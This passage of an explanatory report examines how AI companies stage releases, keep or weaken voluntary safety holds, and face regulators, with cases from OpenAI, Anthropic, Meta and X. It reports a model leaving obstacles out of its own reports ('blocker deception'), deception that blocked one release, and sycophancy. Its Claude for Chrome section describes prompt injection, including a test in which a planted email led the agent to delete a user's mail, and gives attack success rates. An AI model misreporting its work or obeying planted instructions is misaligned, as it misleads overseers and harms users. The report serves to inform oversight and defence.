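It is also doubtful that only release could have exposed this fault. OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in its guidelines for its models, and Georgetown Law points to publicly available test sets for this behaviour. Nobody has shown that those tests would have caught the problem in the April update, but OpenAI launched it without a dedicated test for a hazard it knew about. The case is therefore better evidence for broader testing, and for listening to expert testers, than for the view that release teaches what testing cannot.

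### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers and announce even subtle updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

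OpenAI has since published many more tests of behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that, by its own measure, reduced poor responses by 65–80%. It has also become more open about smaller launches. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, but an October 2026 update to two models came with its own safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers mental health, hallucinations and deception.

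For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) that a model must pass before staff can use it. It also built tests from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, including some for teenagers' emotional reliance. However, the system card's table of contents lists mental health, hallucinations and deception in the first nine chapters, but not sycophancy. OpenAI may measure sycophancy under another name, but a reader looking for the promised sycophancy test would not find it under that one.

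The best evidence that OpenAI kept its word is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, one of the four behaviours on its 2025 list. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI released it despite knowing that it tended to leave obstacles out of its reports, a fault that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses as "blocker deception". The release doesn't necessarily break the promise, since a score can get worse and still be good enough. A model's behaviour can now block its release at OpenAI, but none of these cases shows whether flattery would be enough to do so.

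An outside test of another launch was less favourable. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental notifications for dangerous chats and less "friend"-like behaviour. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. The institute chose its own prompts, and it belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Still, it is easy to check whether an alert arrives. A few thousand deliberate prompts were enough to find these faults, and OpenAI could have run such a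 test before the launch without exposing any teenagers.

OpenAI still moves through its stages quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that selected organisations received GPT-6 Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. A stage that short can reveal crashes, obvious misbehaviour and some attacks, but it is too short to reveal emotional reliance.

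A company can learn from real use while exposing fewer people. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its programming tool, Codex. The new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 tasks would have a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of that size, although a monitor would still have to recognise it. The method supports part of OpenAI's doctrine, because the tasks came from people using earlier systems. It also weakens the case for early release, because the company can learn from those tasks before outsiders get the new model.

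### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic began a staged release of a browser agent, measured how well the safeguard worked and published the results. The agent is a Chrome extension that lets the company's assistant Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Its main hazard is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

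According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the pilot began with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. The company wanted trusted testers whose computers did not hold sensitive or safety-critical systems. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirate websites, and the extension normally asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases.

Anthropic tested the agent in a more autonomous mode on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic said it would widen access gradually as its safeguards improved. It said it wanted to bring these rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not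 set a specific target.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Someone who puts safeguards first would have kept the feature off. Anthropic argued that internal tests cannot reproduce the full variety of users' requests, the sites they visit and the malicious content they encounter there.

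Access then widened in two main steps:

| Stage | Who had access | Attacks in the test | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases | 11.2% |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting | 1.4% with the Opus 4.5 model |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0–0.3% with the newest models |

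When it opened the beta, Anthropic warned that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". For the general release, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attacks succeeded against three of the newest models with all safeguards on, and that 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. By the terms of August 2025, Anthropic kept to its plan, since the rates were much closer to zero before the wide release. Outsiders can check this because Anthropic published figures at each stage, which OpenAI did not do for uploads of people to Sora.

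The rows of the table come from different tests, however, and each new test made the older safeguards look much weaker. In August, Anthropic's safeguards cut successful attacks by about half. On the November test, the original safeguards cut them by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model, while the improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. But on the harder test that Anthropic used in 2026, the best safeguards from November 2025 lowered the same model's rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The agent was therefore far more vulnerable to skilled attackers than the 1.4% rate indicated when Anthropic opened the feature to all Max subscribers.

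This history partly supports staged release. If a company's tests are likely to be too optimistic, it is safer to have 1,000 users than millions while it finds out whether they are. But it isn't clear how much Anthropic learned from those users. It trains Claude on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, professional testers and monitoring of real use, and has not published how many came from each. The stronger attacks that exposed the weakness of the November safeguards came from professional testers, whom Anthropic could have hired without releasing anything.

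A small pilot is also particularly poor at revealing the risk of deliberate attacks. The arithmetic of a trial treats p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets and have little to gain from 1,000 cautious users who avoid banking sites. They have more reason to write attacks for the extension once every paying customer can install it. When Anthropic widened access, it also changed the default so that Claude carries out actions that an automatic check judges safe, unless users choose to approve each action themselves. The pilot could show how the agent behaved among a few careful users who confirmed risky steps, but most customers now use it under different conditions.

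## The view that voluntary holds give way and law must enforce them

A company can promise to finish a safeguard before releasing a feature, or to widen access only as test results improve, and later change its mind. Some former employees, campaigners and researchers expect this whenever a promise becomes expensive to keep, because the company can rewrite it. They conclude that holds will last only if law enforces them.

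The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on the group's monitoring of company policies. It reports that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". The group repeats an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that companies also write the grading standards.

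### The competition argument

The usual explanation is that a company that waits loses customers to one that does not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an academic analysis of AI governance, describes safety spending as a cost that lets rivals undercut a company, so commitments tend to erode. The cost can be considerable. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

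A small model shows when competition defeats a hold. Suppose two companies have finished the same feature and neither has the safeguard. During the wait, the feature would earn each company m from its existing customers. If only one company releases it, that company also takes customers worth s from the other. Early release brings an expected cost r from lawsuits, bad publicity and similar trouble. With m = 4, s = 4 and r = 6, the first company's results are:

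| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 0 | −4 |
| Company releases | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by 2 if it releases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and both lose 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Here it arises when

**m < r < m + s**

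Early release then loses money if both companies do it, but each does it anyway to gain customers or avoid losing them.

A promise changes these numbers only if breaking it is embarrassing enough to raise r, whereas a legal penalty raises r directly. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 2 makes holding the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator punishes only one early release in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, or even more if the company expects to pay it years later.

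The argument depends mostly on s. If no customers would switch, r is larger than m + s and both companies keep their holds without any law. Competition therefore threatens holds on features that attract customers, such as a natural-sounding voice, more than it threatens restrictions few customers notice.

Competition for staff can also give companies a reason to wait. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work on models in August 2026.

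### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Some companies' safety policies take competition into account. These policies cover whole models and catastrophic risks, so they are only indirect evidence about features such as photo editing. But companies rarely publish comparable rules for features, and a hold announced in a single sentence is even easier to revise than a formal policy.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which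 presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Its conditions make it narrower than a general permission to copy careless rivals, but outsiders can easily check only one of them, public acknowledgement. OpenAI judges the others itself, with an internal Safety Advisory Group making recommendations and the company's leadership making the final decision. If several companies adopt similar clauses, one careless release could loosen the requirements at all of them.

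In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical, and the company wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. OpenAI gave no date for the new text in the announcement and did not mention the adjustment clause.

This rewrite began with stricter rules, contrary to what critics of voluntary promises would expect. OpenAI had already isolated its test environments more tightly and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. It had also slowed its work on Astra over the preceding weeks, at what it called "great cost", and its largest planned training run was still on hold days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. So OpenAI was willing to wait for a time even though its closest rival did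 not, at least just after a serious security incident.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came closer to an unconditional hold. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were in place.

At first the policy worked much as intended. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic turned on the required safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and says it could do so alone at a reasonable cost.

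Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
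| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is level with its rivals and some of them are careless. According to the competition argument, that is when a hold will fail.

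Anthropic gave several reasons. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first. Some of the strictest safeguards, it said, might be impossible for one company alone, and it cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

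Anthropic's earlier pledge was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through earlier versions of the policy. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also allowed it to do so if any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could lower if others were lax, whereas it now starts from modest requirements and raises them if others are strict or if it is well ahead.

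Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a pledge that the company would not follow in practice. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to pause. Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards, and now publishes regular reports on its models' risks.

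This history fits the competition argument well. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the most expensive safeguards were required and named competition as a reason. It also agrees with its critics about the remedy, since the new policy describes third-party governance of all the leading developers as probably the best way to apply the policy's recommendations. By 8 July, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four further versions.

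### Studies of kept commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight voluntary promises that the US government obtained in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its systems to find weaknesses, and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

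The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise, because a company that did the work but published no evidence scored zero, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

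At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise to publish. Publishing a document takes little effort, so competition does not explain these failures well.

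Companies that did publish frameworks have often weakened them since. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies, counting changes to, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Of about 300 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are included, those 230 make up slightly less than half of all changes.

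Companies that published an account of their revisions failed to make clear in it what had changed, and in which direction, for 64% of their changes. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose.

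*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI committed in February 2025 to letting outside experts test its safeguards, and that six months later it had weakened that commitment and made several others discretionary.

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute reached a similar verdict in their *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. The institute campaigns against extreme AI risks and chose the indicators, but anyone can check the changes to these pledges against the companies' own documents. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had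 begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

These studies support the claim that companies revise written promises, often making them weaker, but none counts how often companies release a feature before its promised safeguard is ready. A company could weaken its policy on catastrophic risks and still hold back photo uploads until their safeguards are ready.

They also do not show that any law would help. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a changed safety framework within 30 days and justify the change. Zhu found that the share of unidentified changes did not fall afterwards. It was 60% in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. Eight revisions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the requirement has an obvious gap, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Some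 companies also now address the law's requirements in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond the legal requirements.

### Legal duties before a feature launches

Three laws in Britain and the European Union come closer to regulating single features. They require a company to assess certain risks before it makes a change:

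| Law | When the duty applies | What the company must assess | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Before a significant change to a service on which users share content | The risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Before a very large platform adds a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks | Risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
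| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 35 | Before a use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The risks to those people, and the measures against them | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact". The separate duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment covers many AI features because a photograph or recording of an identifiable person is personal data. Britain has kept a very similar rule.

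These laws identify the hazards and require the company to assess them, but they largely let the company decide what threshold a feature must meet and whether to release it. The company also judges first whether a change is "significant" or "critical" enough for the duty to assess to apply. The British and EU platform laws add a duty to reduce the risks, but a company does not need the regulator's approval before it switches a feature on.

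Data protection law comes close to a legally enforced hold in one case. If an assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce sufficiently, the company must consult the regulator before it starts using the data. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the use altogether. A company can avoid this consultation by concluding that its own safeguards have lowered the risk enough.

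Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, gave its British users an AI chatbot called My AI in early 2023. That October the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, provisionally found under these rules that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before launch, particularly to children, and warned that the company might have to stop offering the chatbot in the country. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The law led to a better assessment but did not delay the feature, which stayed available throughout.

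### The TikTok Lite case

In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, got TikTok to suspend a rewards programme. The programme was part of TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that TikTok introduced in France and Spain that April. It gave adult users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive and doubted that TikTok's age checks would keep children out.

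The Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment that Article 34 requires before launch, and TikTok did not deliver it on time. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards programme with an interim measure, a temporary order for urgent cases. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. On 5 August it accepted a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

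The Commission never had to issue the order or prove that anyone had become addicted. It could act quickly because it is much easier to show that a document is missing than to prove harm. The case is therefore a useful precedent for AI features whose developers cannot produce an assessment. But TikTok had little to lose, because the programme was new, ran in only two EU countries, and was not something the main app depended on. A company would probably fight harder for a feature that brought in many customers.

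### The proceedings over Grok

Grok is a harder test of the same duties. The British duty to assess illegal content had been in force for about nine months when sexualised images began to flood X, and the EU's had been in force for longer. Neither duty prevented the release, and British and EU regulators are now examining whether X did what the law required before it.

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. One question was whether X had updated its risk assessments before making significant changes to the service (Ofcom, 2026). In *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected Ofcom to ask why X had not built its later restrictions into the original design. In February and March, Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

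On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that unverified accounts had sometimes been able to reach age-restricted pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X corrected this at once, and Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. In early December, almost eleven months after the investigation began, it was still open and Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision.

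The Online Safety Act also has a gap for AI features, because it does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in private unless they are pornographic. Ofcom can investigate images that people share on X, but it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of this gap (Ofcom, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office opened a case against both X and xAI on 3 February. Its powers concern personal data, so it can examine how xAI developed Grok and whether the company had suitable safeguards against harmful edits.

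The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January. It said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, and whether X had sent the Commission that assessment. Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it in either case. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

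If the Commission agrees, its decision will establish that a platform cannot avoid the duty by treating a built-in chatbot as separate. But the annual reports do not show whether X made a separate assessment before launching image editing, which is the closest parallel to TikTok Lite. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. That week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people, took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules of this kind or should first enforce the ones it has.

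### Objections to relying on law

Regulators mostly act after a feature is in use. Ofcom contacted X five days after interest in the edited pictures rose sharply, which is quick for a regulator but slow compared with how fast Grok was producing them. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than most and blocked Grok altogether within about two weeks, but blocking a whole service is a crude substitute for holding back one feature.

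Formal decisions take far longer. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, the same month as the TikTok Lite case, and found on 3 December that Meta had probably not assessed this risk adequately. Meta can still reply before any final decision or fine. AI companies can release several generations of a feature while such a case is open.

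Supporters of legal enforcement can answer that a law also works through the prospect of punishment. X's country-by-country block on pictures of real people in underwear is some evidence of this, since it followed local law. Ofcom's questions also led X to fix its age restrictions before any ruling. Regulators may become stricter about assessments as they gain experience. In October 2026, Ofcom began to examine whether Meta had failed in its duties to assess the risks from illegal content and the risks to children (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

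Law can also be less flexible than voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and apply one approach across countries with different legal systems. A statute that required a particular age check or filter might still require it after a better one existed. The British and EU duties partly avoid this problem by requiring an assessment and proportionate measures instead of a specific technique, but this leaves more to the company's judgement.

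The most direct objection is that companies have held features back without a regulator's order, as OpenAI did with image input and Voice Engine. Voluntary holds therefore do not always give way. But these cases do not show what OpenAI would have done without any law. A company that could face lawsuits or a privacy investigation has a reason to wait even without an order, and it may describe that reason to the public as safety.

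## Whether safety is the reason when a hold lasts

When a hold lasts, it can be hard to tell whether safety is the reason, as with OpenAI's hold on erotic chat in ChatGPT and Meta's on AI characters for teenagers. Either feature could have embarrassed its company or brought lawsuits, so the company had reasons to hold it back even without any safety rules.

A short calculation shows how strongly a lasting hold suggests that safety is the reason for it. Suppose a safety-led company keeps 95% of its holds, whatever they cost. A convenience-led company keeps 85% of its holds on features it has little reason to release, but only 20% on features that would earn a lot. An observer who thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind then sees it keep one hold.

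| Feature on hold | Safety-led company keeps the hold | Convenience-led company keeps the hold | Chance that the company is safety-led, once the hold has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable or legally dangerous | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Profitable and legally safe | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The last column is the safety-led rate divided by the sum of the two rates, for example 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85). The percentages are invented, but the general result does not depend on them. A hold that does the company little harm is weak evidence, because almost any company would have kept it.

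### How OpenAI announced and shelved adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), he was confident that OpenAI could keep explicit conversations behind an age check and cited a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* points out that he did not say how explicit the erotica could be.

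The feature did not launch in December. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer applications, told reporters that month that the company wanted to improve its age prediction first and expected to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Age prediction software estimates from an account's activity whether its user is under 18. OpenAI introduced it across ChatGPT in January.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. It said it still believed in the principle but wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it would first conduct "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult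 Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside OpenAI had already discussed scrapping the project.

The feature was still off in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, described the project as having no launch date.

OpenAI changed its condition for release. In October 2025 the condition was an age check, which a company can test against a target. By late March it was research into emotional attachment, which could take years, and OpenAI has not said what findings would allow a launch or rule one out. The hold therefore counts as neither kept nor broken, and outsiders cannot tell when it should end.

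### The reasons on record

Most public information about the decision to shelve adult mode comes from the Financial Times, which relied largely on anonymous sources. The Next Web, The Decoder and heise all drew on its report, so they do not independently confirm it.

| Reason | Details | Reported by | Could a better safeguard remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak age check | The software took about 12% of minors for adults | The Decoder | Yes |
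| Illegal content | Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality | The Next Web | Yes |
| Emotional harm | OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature | The Decoder | Only in part |
| Staff doubts | Employees questioned whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission | The Next Web | Probably not |
| Investors | Some saw too little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation | The Next Web | Only in part |
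| Other priorities | OpenAI turned to productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT | The Decoder | No |

OpenAI's earlier safety work led to the problem with illegal content. The company had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them reliably produce some of it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes that the company could not allow and struggled to filter out.

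The advisers had a broader objection: they feared that erotic conversations could lead to unhealthy attachments with serious consequences for mental health, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Even a perfect age check would not have protected an adult who became dependent on the chatbot. According to the Wall Street Journal, the advisers had unanimously objected in January, but OpenAI kept developing the feature for about two more months.

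Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive, and heise writes that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. OpenAI mentioned only the need for research in its statement. These accounts can all be true, since a company may have several reasons and publish only the most respectable one.

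In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led the team that writes the rules for using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that Beiermeister had opposed adult mode and had told colleagues that OpenAI could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister called false. The company also said the departure had nothing to do with any concern Beiermeister had raised.

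Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the evidence behind the discrimination complaint. If Beiermeister's opposition did contribute to the dismissal, then in January OpenAI was still determined to release the feature, and something changed its mind by late March. Otherwise, the episode reveals little about the hold. heise mentions another objector, who reportedly left OpenAI over the plans and said that AI should not replace friends or family.

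### Twelve million minors

The age check is the only reason for the hold that is backed by figures. The Decoder reports that the software misidentified minors as adults in about 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, up to 12 million minors could have passed the check.

The other outlets report slightly different rates, with heise giving more than 10% and The Next Web about 10%. The Next Web takes its figure to mean that one in ten users could end up in the wrong group, which would include adults mistaken for minors. An adult classed as a minor gets a refusal and can object, while a minor classed as an adult gets explicit conversations and has little reason to report the error.

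The figure of 12 million also depends on several assumptions:

- **The number of minors is right.** Many young users give a false age or none, so OpenAI can only estimate how many it has.
- **The software does as well in use as it did in testing.** Teenagers who want adult mode have a reason to imitate adults, which could push the error rate above 12%.
- **Nothing else stands in the way.** Altman had promised erotica only to verified adults. If a further identity check had stopped nine in ten of the minors who got past the software, 1.2 million would have remained.
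- **Every minor who could get in would do so.** If only one in ten tried, the number would again be 1.2 million.

If the software reassesses accounts as people use them, a minor whom it stops this week may pass next week. If each minor had an independent 12% chance of passing each week, about 72% would pass at least once in ten weeks (1 − 0.88^10). Real assessments are not independent, because the same teenager tends to write in the same way, so the true share would be lower than 72%, though still higher than 12%.

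According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said in its defence that its software performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but neither settles whether the software was good enough for this feature in a product with so many young users. With 100 million minors using the product each week, OpenAI would need an error rate of 0.1% to let through no more than 100,000 of them, and its actual rate was 12%.

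A stricter setting would have let fewer minors through but turned away more adults, because age prediction software treats users as adults only if the estimated probability that they are adults is above a cut-off. Suppose that ChatGPT had 800 million adult users a week and misclassified 10% of them as minors. Then 80 million adults would have to prove their age. The remaining 720 million and the 12 million minors would together be more than 98% adult. A company can make the same result look good or bad by choosing which percentage to publish.

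OpenAI could have asked for identity documents from everyone who wanted adult mode. This would probably have kept out more minors, but it would also have linked people's names to their erotic conversations. Other checks have weaknesses too. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) mentions children who drew facial hair on themselves to fool software that estimates age from a face. Still, a company that expected adult mode to be very profitable would have had a strong reason to try document checks before giving up. OpenAI shelved the feature instead, which fits the report that investors saw little profit in it but also fits the advisers' worries about adults.

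The age check still mattered after OpenAI shelved adult mode. In August 2026 OpenAI began to move every user it could identify as under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). If the error rate was still 12%, about 12 million minors a week would have stayed in the ordinary version, without the protections for teenagers. But the ordinary version refuses to write erotica, so the error does less harm than it would have with adult mode.

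### Meta's AI characters for teenagers

Meta's AI characters are chatbots with invented personalities that people can message on services such as Instagram. Meta let teenagers use them before it had built parental controls. KSL NewsRadio recalls that in 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents according to which Meta's chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

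That October Meta promised that parents would be able to switch off private chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see which topics their children discussed. It planned to introduce these controls early in 2026 and to leave the characters available to teenagers in the meantime. On 23 January 2026 it announced instead that teenagers worldwide would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks, until a new version with parental controls was ready. Meta explained that parents had asked for more insight and control. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

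The announcement came ten days before a trial in New Mexico. The state accused Meta of breaking its consumer protection law and harming children. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records a jury trial from 2 February to 24 March and a second trial, before a judge, in May. Meta has added tools for parents since then, but it has also been under legal pressure almost continuously:

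| 2026 | What Meta did for teenagers and parents | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| January | Announced the pause on AI characters | New Mexico's first trial was about to begin |
| February and March | – | The jury found 75,000 violations and set penalties of $375 million |
| April | Let parents see the topics of teenagers' AI chats in its apps | – |
| May | – | A judge heard New Mexico's second case |
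| July | Announced alerts to parents when a chat suggests a risk of suicide | – |
| August | Agreed to new limits on Facebook and Instagram | The New Mexico judge ruled against Meta, and a coalition of states began a trial and then settled |
| October | Extended the topic summaries to the separate Meta AI app | – |

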